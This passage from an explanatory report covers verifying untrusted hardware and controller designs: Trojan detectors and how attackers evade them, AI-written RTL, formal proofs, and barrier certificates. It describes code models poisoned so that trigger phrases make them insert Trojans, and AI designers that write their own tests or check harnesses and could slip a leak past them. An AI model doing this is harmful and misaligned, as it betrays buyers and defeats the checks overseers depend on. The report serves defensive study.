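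UCI works best when the legitimate value has its own wire, which depends on how the attacker writes the circuit. Zhang and colleagues' VeriTrust avoids this problem by using truth tables. It takes the table for the logic feeding each output and register, treats every row that never occurred in testing as free to take any value, and then looks for inputs that have become unnecessary. In the table for *f*, no test produces a row with *t* = 1, and *f* equals *n* on all the other rows. The circuit could therefore do without *t* and *k*, so VeriTrust reports them as suspicious.

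This result holds however the attacker arranges the gates, but it depends on the tests, because a legitimate function that nobody tested looks just like a Trojan. VeriTrust also assumes that the tests are trustworthy, that they would catch any Trojan they activated, and that the Trojan has at least one trigger input that the normal function doesn't use.

FANCI, which a group at Columbia University introduced in 2013, doesn't need tests. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* that it calculates a control value for each input of a piece of logic. This is the fraction of rows in the truth table where flipping that input changes the output. Each input of an XOR gate has a control value of 1. In the logic that sets *t*, an input bit makes a difference only if the other 63 bits already match, which is true of 2 rows out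 of 2^64, so its control value is about 1 in 9 × 10^18. A table of that size is too big to build, so FANCI estimates the values from a sample of rows. It flags wires whose inputs have too little influence, on the assumption that malicious logic rarely affects anything.

### When the attacker knows the method

A year after UCI was published, *Defeating UCI*, by Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, presented malicious circuits that passed the design's tests and that UCI failed to flag. Two of UCI's inventors were on the team.

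FANCI's developers arranged a tougher trial of their tool at the 2013 Embedded Systems Challenge, where research groups hid backdoors in chip designs, many of them built specifically to get past FANCI. The defenders had about three days to check all the designs and spent about an hour analysing each one by hand. According to Waksman and colleagues, they caught every stealthy backdoor, including one that waited for a 66-bit code, but missed most of the backdoors that were often active, such as one that the reset signal switched on. FANCI is designed not to flag these, and its developers argue that ordinary testing should find them. A few large designs would have taken the tool more than three days, so it analysed only part of them.

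FANCI and VeriTrust had both flagged all the Trojans in Trust-Hub, a public collection of test circuits. *DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) then presented a systematic way to redesign a Trojan's trigger so that these methods no longer detect the Trojan, without changing its malicious behaviour. Zhang, Yuan and Xu had all worked on VeriTrust. The paper also discusses how to extend the detection methods to catch the redesigned Trojans, but the extensions generally need a lot of computation.

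Stricter settings offer only limited help. FANCI flags wires whose influence falls below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues note in *DeTrust* that a low threshold can miss Trojans, while a high one flags many innocent wires that engineers then have to examine. Guo and colleagues object that an attacker can evade methods that look for rare events by choosing a less rare one. A clean result from UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI is good evidence against a Trojan copied from the older literature, but weak evidence against one designed by an attacker who knows the published research.

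### Proving where the key can go

Instead of looking for suspicious logic, a buyer can also use information-flow checking to try to prove that a secret never reaches the wrong place. The buyer has to specify a property, such as "the key never influences the status pin", but doesn't need a model of what the rest of the block should do.

A verifier can check the property by building a miter from two copies of the suspect block that differ only in their keys. A solver then searches for a case in which their status pins differ. If there is none in any clock cycle, the key doesn't influence the pin. If the Trojan sends the key to that pin, the solver can work backwards to the 64-bit trigger much as it did in equivalence checking, but without a clean version of the design. The check also covers undefined commands and idle cycles, unless someone excludes them from the proof.

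A secrecy property misses a Trojan that sends the key out in place of the encrypted data. Encrypted data depends on the key even in an honest block, so the two copies will differ at that output and the buyer has to exempt it from the property. Comparing the output with the cipher's standard would catch the leak, but the buyer would again need a reference. Detecting a timing leak requires a separate property, for example that the key never influences the clock cycle in which the result appears. No proof about the RTL alone can rule out a leak through power use, and a secrecy property would also miss a Trojan that only shuts the chip down.

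A second way is to label signals. In the scheme Guo and colleagues describe, every signal carries a sensitivity level as well as its logical value, and rules determine how sensitivity passes from one signal to the next. The simplest rule would mark a gate's output as secret whenever any input is secret. This is safe but often too strict. XORing a key bit with itself always gives 0, which reveals nothing, yet the rule would still mark the result as secret. It would also mark the encrypted data as secret, so somebody has to write an exception for encryption, and a careless exception could let the leak through.

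Proof-carrying hardware, in which the vendor supplies a proof and the customer checks it, can use these labels. The customer gives the vendor a functional specification and a list of security properties. The vendor writes the RTL, translates it and the properties into the language of Coq, a proof assistant, and writes the proofs. In the more advanced version, the labels update after every clock cycle until they settle. The customer first confirms that the key and other secrets have the right labels at the start, because a proof about an unlabelled key is worthless. The customer then checks whether any settled label shows a secret at an output where it doesn't belong, and finally runs the proof checker. Researchers have applied the method to circuits for two standard ciphers, DES and AES.

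If the customer translates the delivered RTL independently, a vendor whose encryption block leaks the key through the status pin can't supply a valid proof that the pin doesn't leak it. But the same vendor could supply a valid proof about the status pin if the block leaked the key with the encrypted data instead. The proofs cover only the properties on the customer's list. Guo and colleagues propose a shared library of properties so that each customer doesn't have to write a list from scratch. The library would prevent oversights, but it could include only properties that somebody had thought of.

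### Detectors that learn from examples

Machine learning can search for Trojans without hand-written properties or rules. A program trains on designs that people have labelled as clean or malicious, then classifies new ones. Language models have made this easier because they can read RTL directly. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys their growing use for analysing designs, reasoning about threats and writing the materials for tests and proofs.

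Few real Trojans are available for training detectors. *TrojanLoC* therefore used the language model GPT-4.1 to insert a Trojan of each of four types into about 4,000 clean Verilog designs, producing more than 17,000 malicious designs with a label on every line. It also removed comments about the Trojans and replaced telltale variable names so that the detector couldn't rely on them. A language model trained on RTL turns each design, and each line, into a list of numbers, which a smaller program classifies.

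The table below gives the reported F1 scores for whole modules. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the detector finds, and a perfect score is 1. GNN4TJ and TrojanSAINT are older detectors that analyse a graph of the circuit. GPT-4o is a general language model that was given only the code and a question. The last row is calculated for a detector that flags every module, given that about 80% of the modules contained a Trojan.

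| Detector | Accuracy | F1 on Trojans | F1 on clean modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| TrojanSAINT | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| TrojanLoC, best version | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Calling every module a Trojan | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0 |

TrojanSAINT does no better on Trojans than the trivial detector, so the column for clean modules is more informative. TrojanLoC does well in that column too, but its scores imply that it wrongly flags roughly 4% of clean modules. If one module in a thousand contained a Trojan, which is probably still far more than in commercial designs, TrojanLoC would raise about 40 false alarms for every Trojan.

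Finding the malicious lines is harder but arguably more useful. TrojanLoC reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.93, the average of 0.96 on clean lines and 0.89 on malicious ones. When it ranked lines by how suspicious they were, the malicious ones consistently appeared in the top 3–5%. An engineer reading a large purchased block could start with the top-ranked lines, even if the detector isn't reliable enough to clear the rest.

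In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) present a chatbot for hardware security engineers. Its headline score of 87.73% is the share of factual claims that an expert judged correct in its answers to 40 questions about hardware security, not a detection rate. The only evidence on detection is a case study in which the researchers planted a Trojan in an AES S-box, the part of the cipher that substitutes one byte for another. The Trojan was triggered by a sequence of three bytes, which had a probability of about 6 × 10^-8, and then leaked a key through a status light.

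VeriChat ran open-source design tools on the code and found seven flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) that an S-box doesn't need. It then wrote a simulation that triggered the Trojan, and on its third attempt it wrote a useful property, which a model checker used to confirm the leak. This is impressive for a chatbot, but the test was easy because one of the extra flip-flops was named "trojan_armed" and the trigger sequence was visible in the code. The final property applied only after that sequence, so the formal check confirmed a Trojan that VeriChat had already found.

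None of these scores measures performance against an adversary who knows the detector. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training and test Trojans for *TrojanLoC*, from the same kind of instructions, so the detector may have partly learned how GPT-4.1 writes malicious code. *TrojanLoC* also doesn't mention keeping all versions of a base design on the same side of the train-test split, so the detector may have seen close relatives of the circuits it was tested on. The scores are still informative, but they don't measure how well the detector would find Trojans written by hand.

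An attacker with a copy of the detector could keep rewriting a Trojan until it passed. *DeTrust* raises the same concern about FANCI, which attackers can run on their own designs. UCI and VeriTrust are a little better protected, because their results depend on tests that the buyer can keep secret. The record of these older methods is the best available guide to how far to trust a benchmark score. VeriTrust and FANCI caught every Trojan in the standard collection, but a way to evade them followed within about a year. There is little reason to expect a learned detector to hold up better, at least until somebody has seriously tried to defeat it.

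*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* (Haider, Jin and colleagues, 2014) argues that detection methods should aim to catch any Trojan from an enormous, precisely defined class, with a negligible chance of missing one, rather than achieve a low miss rate on a fixed list of known Trojans. An information-flow proof already does something like this for one kind of payload. If the proof shows that the key can't influence the status pin, no Trojan in that RTL can send the key there, however its author wrote the trigger.

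## What changes when an AI system writes the chip design?

A proof about RTL holds no matter who wrote the code, which matters more now that AI systems write some of it. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes the company's first custom chip, built to run language models. AI helped optimise the chip's arithmetic circuits, and the team took nine months to go from the initial design to tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) reports that the company's models also improved processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. OpenAI is using the same approach on hardware from the chipmaker AMD.

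Engineers led the work on Jalapeño, while other projects leave almost everything to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word requirements document for a simple RISC-V processor. Within 12 hours, the agent had completed layouts for several versions. The processor reached 1.48 GHz, short of the required 1.6 GHz, and the team compares its performance to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. These figures come from design tools and simulation, and the team reports no fabricated chip. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described a new version of the system that spent about 80 hours on a more ambitious design, an accelerator for language models that compresses their working memory.

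LLM agents have also produced designs that run on real hardware. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), they extended a basic RISC-V core and tested the results on an FPGA board. A person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop, while the agents wrote the RTL and did the detailed design and verification.

### Rewriting a trusted circuit

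When an AI system rewrites a trusted block, the buyer can use the old block as a reference. An equivalence checker can compare the two versions on every input, so the buyer doesn't need to trust the AI system. If the AI system slipped the key leak into a faster version of the encryption block, the solver could work backwards to the 64-bit trigger, just as it could if a compromised synthesis tool had added the leak. The same check catches accidental errors.

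The comparison is harder for arithmetic circuits, especially multipliers. An AI system could help by saving its work after each small change, so that the checker can compare each version with the next, as in Intel's chain of intermediate designs.

An equivalence proof also does not cover power use. Some encryption blocks protect their keys by masking, which mixes the secret data with random bits so that power measurements reveal little about it. The random bits cancel out before the result leaves the block, so a program told to make the block smaller could remove the masking without changing any output. The equivalence checker would accept the new version even though it had lost this protection. Anyone who lets an AI system optimise a masked block therefore needs a separate check that the masking is still there.

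The buyer also has to consider who supplies the checker. Synopsys (2026), one of the two main vendors of equivalence checkers, announced in September a multi-year preferred-partner agreement with OpenAI and a joint product called GPT-Synopsys. A buyer who distrusts a design written by OpenAI's models therefore has a reason to repeat the check with a tool from Cadence or an open-source one, although the agreement isn't evidence of any weakness in Synopsys's checkers.

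### When the designer also writes the tests

A design generated from a short text has no earlier version to compare it with. Krishna and colleagues could check theirs against the RISC-V standard instead, and they gave their agent access to Spike, an independently written simulator of that standard. The agent wrote its own tests for each module and fixed the module until it passed them. It then ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the processor's register contents and memory accesses with Spike's.

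This caught real bugs. In one test, the third register write put a value into register 5, when Spike had written a different value to register 2. The agent traced the mismatch to a jump instruction, after which the processor executed an instruction it had already fetched and should have discarded. Almost any program would expose a bug like that, but the agent's test programs, which included a standard benchmark, would almost certainly not activate a Trojan with a 64-bit trigger.

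The agent also controlled how the comparison worked. According to its design notes, the processor suppresses a write signal for register 0 so that writes to that register don't appear in the Spike comparison. This is harmless because register 0 always contains zero in RISC-V, but it shows how easily a designer that builds its own test can adjust the circuit to suit the test.

Omissions from the requirements also affect the design. Krishna and colleagues' document required an average of no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. The agent added a counter to its tests and met that target, but it sometimes produced a much slower design when the requirement was left out. Krishna and colleagues conclude that a specification has to be tight and measurable. The requirement that matters most to a distrustful buyer, that the chip contain nothing beyond what was specified, is hard to write that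 way.

An agent may write several of the things a reviewer would normally use to check its design. The table shows how the key leak could get past each of them, either through malice or because the agent built the same misunderstanding into both the design and the check.

| What the designing AI also writes | How the leak could pass | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | No test uses the secret value | Write some tests independently and keep them private |
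| Assertions, the properties that a model checker tries to prove | None of them mentions the leaking output | Write secrecy properties for every output |
| Software model of the circuit | The model contains the same leak | Use a model based on the cipher's public standard |
| Settings for the formal check | An assumption excludes the secret value | Read the assumptions, or generate the settings with a simple program |

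Using several AI systems is only a partial remedy. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, a GPT model or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated and reviewed the work in some runs, while a smaller Qwen model wrote the code. The coordinating model specified how to verify each change and what would count as success. This is better than having the Qwen model judge its own code, but a compromised coordinator could both request a Trojan and approve it.

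Two honest models could also make the same mistake if they learned from the same examples. *Design Conductor 2.0* mentions an objection to the earlier processor, that the task was easier because open-source RISC-V cores may have been in the models' training data. This also matters to a reviewer because, if a public core has a subtle flaw, one model could copy the flaw into the design and another could copy it into the reference.

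Krishna and colleagues expect design teams to move verification to the start of a project, so an agent has tests to guide it before it writes any RTL. If the buyer writes those tests, the tests are also independent of the designer. The buyer should still hold some back, since a designer that has seen every test can work around them all.

### A software model as the specification

*FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI system a written specification and a C program that computes what the circuit should compute, which is a much better starting point than text alone.

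FormalRTL first uses a compiler to find which functions in the C program depend on which others. It starts with the functions that depend on no others. For each one, a language model writes RTL, and a checker called hw-cbmc tries to prove that it matches the C function. If it doesn't match, the checker supplies an input for which the two give different results, and another agent uses that input to correct the code, with up to 20 attempts. Once a piece passes, the system can use it in larger ones.

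The researchers tested this on 16-bit floating-point circuits and on circuits for HiFloat8, an 8-bit number format used in a recent AI chip. The largest case needed more than 1,000 lines of RTL. The first draft of many modules usually failed, but the agents corrected most of them within the limit. Modules at the top of a design passed on the first try more often than the smaller ones below them, apparently because the system had already verified their components. The test cases were mainly arithmetic, and Li and colleagues leave complex control logic for later work.

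The buyer has to trust the C program, but not the language model that wrote the RTL, because the proof checks the RTL against the C program. People wrote the references for both sets of circuits. The reference for the 16-bit circuits came from an established Berkeley library, and the researchers wrote the HiFloat8 programs by hand. If a company also had the AI write the C program, a proof would show only that the AI's RTL matched its own C program.

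A less obvious weakness is the harness, the short piece of code that sets up the comparison. It makes the checker give both versions the same inputs and require the same outputs. If the circuit takes several clock cycles to finish, the harness also specifies how many. In FormalRTL, the same language model writes both the RTL and the harness. If the model added an assumption that the input never equals the value that triggers the key leak, the check would miss the leak. If the harness covered only the first calculation after a reset, the check would miss a Trojan that activates on the thousandth.

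This is fairly easy to fix. A harness is mostly a list of inputs, a list of outputs and a number of cycles, so a person can read it much faster than 1,000 lines of RTL. A simple program could also generate it without a language model. Either way, the buyer still depends on the checker, and commercial tools of this kind have accepted hardware that didn't match its C program.

### Code models trained to insert Trojans

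An AI system could also write a Trojan because somebody trained it to. Models that write Verilog learn largely from public code, which an attacker can add to. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who tampers with typically 1% to 5% of the training data. The trained model adds a Trojan when a request contains certain words and otherwise writes normal code.

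The three attacks they tested differ in how easily a user might notice the trigger words. One uses a meaningless string of letters, and another uses the sentence "Make sure the code is correct." The third activates when a user asks for a "security Verilog module", a phrase that a careful engineer might well type. On average, the attacks succeeded 89% of the time.

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The researchers' defence, Semantic Consensus Decoding, calculates these probabilities twice, once from the full request and once from a shortened version. A small second model shortens the request by removing every word that doesn't affect what the circuit does. For example, it reduces a request for a "security" 8-bit counter with clean code to a request for an 8-bit counter. If the two sets of probabilities differ sharply,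 the removed words are probably influencing the code in a suspicious way, and the method gives more weight to those from the shortened request.

Across three code models, this cut the average success rate to 2.16% on one set of design tasks and 1.39% on another. The models also wrote about as much correct code as before, or more. But those rates are still high for a large project. If an engineer used a triggering phrase in 100 requests, and each had an independent 2.16% chance of producing a Trojan, the chance of at least one Trojan would be about 89%.

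The method also assumes that attackers choose trigger words that don't affect the circuit's function. Yang and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. One is that a rare combination of technical requirements might never appear in a victim's request, while a common one would activate the Trojan too often and risk exposure. They also note that all the published attacks they reviewed fit this pattern. But an attacker who wants encryption keys could use a cipher's name as the trigger. The name would appear in exactly the requests that interest the attacker, and the method would have to keep it when shortening the request. Yang and colleagues suggest other defences against such attacks.

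The Trojan in their experiments is a hidden register that copies a module's input, which could leak through a side channel such as power use. It doesn't change any output, so it passes functional tests and equivalence checks. Synthesis software would normally delete a register that feeds nothing, so the malicious code includes an instruction to keep it. A buyer can easily search the RTL for such instructions and ask for a reason for each one. A Trojan that changes an output under rare conditions wouldn't need the instruction. In *CITADEL*, Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found that language models can write Trojans that large-scale random simulation doesn't detect.

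Defences like Semantic Consensus Decoding protect the person who uses the code model. A buyer who receives finished RTL usually can't tell which model wrote it or what prompt it was given, and so has to examine the code as if the designer were hostile.

### Radio circuits that nobody can explain

Radio-frequency circuits handle continuously varying signals, so a checker that reasons about ones and zeros can't verify them. *RFChipAgent* (2026) presents agents that choose a circuit structure, draw the schematic, set up simulations and adjust the components. The agents designed a circuit for the 60 GHz band in about two hours for $156.20, and the best candidate met every specification in simulation. An engineer can at least read the schematic they draw. Some other programs shape the metal of a radio circuit directly, and may produce irregular patterns in which no engineer can say what each part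 does.

A buyer can accept such a circuit without an explanation if measurements cover enough of its behaviour. The usual measurements are S-parameters, which describe how much of a signal passes between connections and how much bounces back, and the noise figure, which describes how much noise the circuit adds. RFChipAgent's candidates were judged by the same quantities.

How much these measurements prove depends on what the circuit contains. A piece of shaped metal responds in proportion to the signal it receives, and its response doesn't change over time, so its S-parameters across all frequencies determine the output at its connections for any input signal. Strange-looking metal also can't contain a trigger by itself, because a trigger needs a component that reacts differently to different signals.

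Transistors react differently to signals of different strengths, so an amplifier that behaves well at one strength may not at another. The tester has to repeat the measurements at many strengths, frequencies and settings, and can never try every combination. S-parameters also don't show what a circuit radiates into its surroundings, so the tester has to measure that separately with an antenna. For an unexplained circuit with transistors, the measurements can confirm that the radio works, but they can't rule out a response to one unusual signal.

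### Proofs that no person reads

AI systems can also write proofs, and this is the change that most helps a distrustful buyer. Krishna and colleagues cite common estimates that verification takes more than half of the spending on a chip design. Full mathematical proofs used to need so much specialist labour that few companies attempted them.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher directed a small group of AI agents using consumer subscriptions. In five weeks, they went from application code, through a verified compiler, to a RISC-V processor ready for manufacture on a community shuttle, a shared production run that makes small designs affordable. No person wrote any of the RTL or reviewed any of the proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program at the core of the proof assistant, checked the proofs, and a SAT solver checked equivalence at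 the boundary with the silicon design.

A second project, *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), deals with a much harder kind of processor, in which several cores share a memory and run instructions out of program order to save time. The theorem states that a simpler official description of the instruction set allows everything such a machine does. The proof is written in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and applies to any number of cores and buffers of any size. A model checker would have to examine each configuration separately, and the larger ones would probably have too many states to check.

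AI agents wrote most of this proof. They could change intermediate statements freely, because Rocq's checks would reject a false one and a useless one would do no harm. They needed a person's approval to change the agreed hardware design or specification. When the agents extended the official description to cover how a processor finds and decodes its instructions, the researchers read about 500 lines of the resulting definitions. The agents still needed human guidance to add atomic instructions, which read and change memory in one indivisible step.

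A proof assistant doesn't check whether a theorem is useful, so a reviewer can skip the proof but has to read the theorem, its assumptions and every definition it uses. An agent could prove that the key never reaches the status pin while the chip is in reset, which would be true but almost useless. It could also add an assumption that no real chip satisfies and from which any conclusion follows.

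Proofs can also cover existing designs, such as the RTL that *Rtl2lean* translates into Lean. When a proof gets stuck, the system sends the unfinished goal and Lean's error message to a language model. The model suggests an intermediate statement, which the system can use only after Lean accepts a proof of it. Automation like this makes proof-carrying hardware much more practical, because the vendor's AI can do the work that once required specialists.

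A proof about the design doesn't guarantee that the finished chip will work correctly. According to *CktFormalizer*, gate timing and the electrical effects of the wiring need separate checks. Timing also matters at a higher level, since a proof that an out-of-order processor obeys its instruction set doesn't rule out a leak like Spectre unless the proof covers timing too.

Full proofs are therefore already practical for a small processor, and AI has made them feasible for some complicated ones. None of these projects produced a full proof for a complete commercial chip with dozens of bought-in blocks. Easier proofs won't help the buyer verify a block whose RTL they can't read, but they give the buyer a stronger case for demanding that the vendor prove properties of it.

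## Can a controller designed by an AI be proved safe for the machine it runs?

A controller reads sensors and drives a motor, valve or power converter. Its control law is the rule that turns readings into commands, and engineers call the machine the controller runs the plant. AI systems can now write control laws as well as RTL, and a buyer may have no more reason to trust the control laws than the RTL. A proof about RTL can stop at the chip's pins, but a proof about a controller also has to cover the physical behavior of the plant, such as the movement of water, gears or current.

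The buyer writes down a plant model (equations for how the machine responds to commands), the states the machine may start in and the states it must never reach. The designer can still do most of the work, which is to find a control law and a certificate that this law keeps the modelled machine out of the forbidden states. The buyer then checks the certificate against the model.

### Barrier certificates

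A common certificate for this purpose is a barrier function, *B*, which assigns a number to every state of the plant. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions for it:

1. *B* is positive in every unsafe state.
2. *B* is zero or negative in every starting state.
3. Wherever *B* is exactly zero, the plant moves in a direction that makes *B* fall.

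*B* is at or below zero when the plant starts. For the plant to reach an unsafe state, *B* would have to rise above zero, and the third condition rules that out. The barrier serves the same purpose as an inductive invariant for a circuit with memory.

Checking the third condition takes algebra rather than simulation. If the quantities *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on describe the plant and change at rates *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, then *B* changes at the rate (∂*B*/∂*x*₁)*f*₁ + (∂*B*/∂*x*₂)*f*₂ + …. This sum has to be negative wherever *B* is zero.

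Suppose a water tank overflows when its level *h* reaches 200 cm. The level starts between 50 and 150 cm. Customers draw water, which lowers the level by 4 to 8 cm a minute, and a pump can raise it by up to 16 cm a minute. An untrusted designer proposes having the pump add (210 − *h*)/10 cm a minute, and supplies the certificate *B* = *h* − 180.

At 200 cm or more, *B* is at least 20, so it is positive in every unsafe state. At the start it is at most −30. It equals zero only at 180 cm, where the pump adds 3 cm a minute and the outlet removes at least 4, so the level falls by at least 1 cm a minute. The water therefore can't rise past 180 cm, so the tank can't overflow.

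The designer might have hidden a rule in the control law, such as one that runs the pump at full power when the level is between 137 and 138 cm. The tank still wouldn't overflow, because the level would stop at 180 cm. A rule that waited for the thousandth day would need a counter, which would become part of the state, so the third condition would have to hold on that day too. The certificate doesn't rule out the tank running dry, because nobody listed an empty tank as unsafe.

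The argument also requires the pump to respond continuously, which a digital controller only approximates. If this controller measured the level every 15 minutes, it could read 50 cm, set the pump to 16 cm a minute and leave it there. With an outflow of 4 cm a minute, the tank would overflow before the next reading. For controllers that act in steps, the third condition has to compare *B* before and after each step.

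### Checking a controller that an AI has learned

A buyer can give the conditions to an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic. The buyer asks for a counterexample, such as a level of 180 cm and an outflow between 4 and 8 at which *B* doesn't fall. If the solver proves that none exists, the condition holds. As with circuits, it doesn't matter whether a person, a neural network or a language model made the proposal.

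In *BarrierBench*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) had language models propose barriers for 100 systems, 68 of which also needed a control law. Their program first tested each proposal on 5,000 sampled states, then sent those that passed to a solver and returned any counterexamples to the model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 90 of the systems this way, compared with 41 from a single prompt.

The systems had between one and eight dimensions, meaning that one to eight quantities were needed to describe the state. The tank has one. For comparison, a rigid drone has 12, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. In one of the four-dimensional examples, the plant starts within 0.3 of the origin and must stay within 2.5 of it. The model supplied four short formulas for the controls and a barrier that is zero on a sphere of radius 2.

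Published certificates can fail a strict check because some tools skip a small region around the plant's resting point or accept an answer that is correct only within a tolerance. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) rechecked 19 certificates from five earlier methods without these allowances, and only 11 passed. A buyer who distrusts the designer should therefore ask for certificates that meet the exact conditions, since a dishonest designer could hide something in a gap that would be harmless in an honest design.

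Cao and colleagues' system uses the proof assistant Lean when its solvers cannot settle a condition. In one two-dimensional example, solvers quickly confirmed three of four conditions. The fourth included a cosine and covered an unlimited range of states, and the only suitable solver timed out. A language model then proved it in Lean on the third attempt. The model could change the proof but not the statement being proved, and a separate check rejected proofs that were unfinished or added axioms.

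This system verified 81 of 105 test problems, which covered stability as well as safety. Only 25 of the problems had five or more dimensions. The system verified 66 of the 80 problems from the literature and 15 of the 25 that the team added, most of which were larger or harder.

Neural networks make the check harder. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for neural controllers assume full knowledge of the plant and rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks. Kranzlmüller and colleagues address the scaling problem by building the proof into the training of a neural barrier. Ordinary training measures a network's error at sample points, but their method takes whole regions of states, calculates bounds that are certain to contain every output, and penalises the worst value within those bounds. When the penalty reaches zero, all three conditions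 hold everywhere. A buyer can recalculate the bounds for the finished network instead of trusting the designer's report of a zero penalty.

Some machines face random disturbances with no firm limit, so the best available guarantee is a probability. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trained controllers and certificates together for four such systems, each with at least a 95% chance of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state. Its certificates covered systems with at most five dimensions, which is enough for a tank, a motor or a simple robot joint, but far too few for a detailed model of a power grid.

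### How the tank can overflow anyway

Suppose debris blocks the tank's outlet. At 180 cm the pump still adds 3 cm a minute but nothing leaves, so the third condition fails. The level climbs towards 210 cm, more and more slowly, and passes 200 cm after about 11 minutes. The algebra was correct, but it assumed an outflow between 4 and 8 cm a minute.

The table shows how each of the proof's assumptions could fail. Except in the first row, the outlet removes 4 cm a minute.

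| Assumption | What goes wrong | Change in level at 180 cm | Time from 180 cm to overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances stay within their bounds | Debris blocks the outlet | +3 cm a minute | 11 minutes |
| The plant model is correct | A forgotten pipe adds 4 cm a minute | +3 cm a minute | 11 minutes |
| The sensor is honest | It reads 40 cm too low | +3 cm a minute | 11 minutes |
| The chip executes the control law | A Trojan runs the pump at full power | +12 cm a minute | 100 seconds |

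Engineers can set a bound on the outflow by measuring it for a year and adding a safety margin. This is reasonable for ordinary customers, but an attacker who can reach the outlet valve could exceed the bound. The chip is a separate problem because a proof about its RTL doesn't cover the fabricated silicon.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs for much more than tanks. It argues that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check the AI's proofs whatever its intentions. Drones would not fly, and DNA synthesisers would not run, without a proof that the action met a safety specification.

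*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed scheme with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. For the tank, the model is the equations with their bounds on outflow, the specification is the 200 cm limit, and the verifier is the solver. The model may be wrong, and the paper suggests including that possibility in the guarantee. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model will be safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*.

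This bound weakens quickly. With one step per second and a one in a million chance of error at each step, it guarantees about a 92% chance of safety over a day but only 7% over 30 days. The true risk may be much lower, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof can't show that.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to extend their guarantees to it. Dickson gives the example of NASA's Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers formally verified properties of its software, but they didn't verify the landing itself, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software. Another example is self-driving cars. Companies have spent heavily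 on verifying them but still offer no proof that they won't crash.

Dickson also doubts that AI will help enough. It can speed up the proofs, but much of the difficulty is in building the model, writing the specification and measuring the starting state. Judging whether a new virus is harmful might require simulating a human body for years, while a leading effort in 2022 simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

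Nora Ammann, who now directs a research programme on this kind of assurance at ARIA, a British government research funder, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be useful without being exact. It only has to allow for everything the real system might do. The tank model already works this way, because it assumes only that the outflow will stay between 4 and 8 cm a minute, without predicting how much water customers will use. Ammann suggests rejecting a virus if any of its proteins might let it into a human cell. This would block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

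Omohundro proposed a still narrower proof in a comment on Ammann's post. The synthesiser would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, so the proof would have to show that the machine made only listed sequences and would not have to cover human biology. Another commenter, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, was unpersuaded and called the wider programme "vaporware". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds had said that the biological proofs would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

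Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds make the stronger argument about human bodies and open-ended harm. Ammann largely concedes this by recommending the approach for scientifically well-understood, non-chaotic domains such as electrical grids, and not for chatbots. Their objection is much weaker for a pump or a motor, whose physics is well known and which its owner can measure. Even there, the result always depends on assumptions, but the buyer has a short list of them to defend instead of an unlimited number of situations to test.

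A demonstration on a large real plant would help answer the question, but ARIA has cancelled a call that might have led to one. According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme dropped its planned second call for applications that combine software with physical machinery, and moved its focus to cybersecurity. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure of the method. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology. The first round of physical projects continues.

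Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the machine described by the proof is the one in front of them. Ammann proposes using cryptography to attach the proof to a particular machine, but acknowledges that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists this as an open problem.

### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

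A buyer can also let an unproven controller run the machine, with a backup that takes over when the machine gets too close to danger. In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor triggers the switch to a simpler one.

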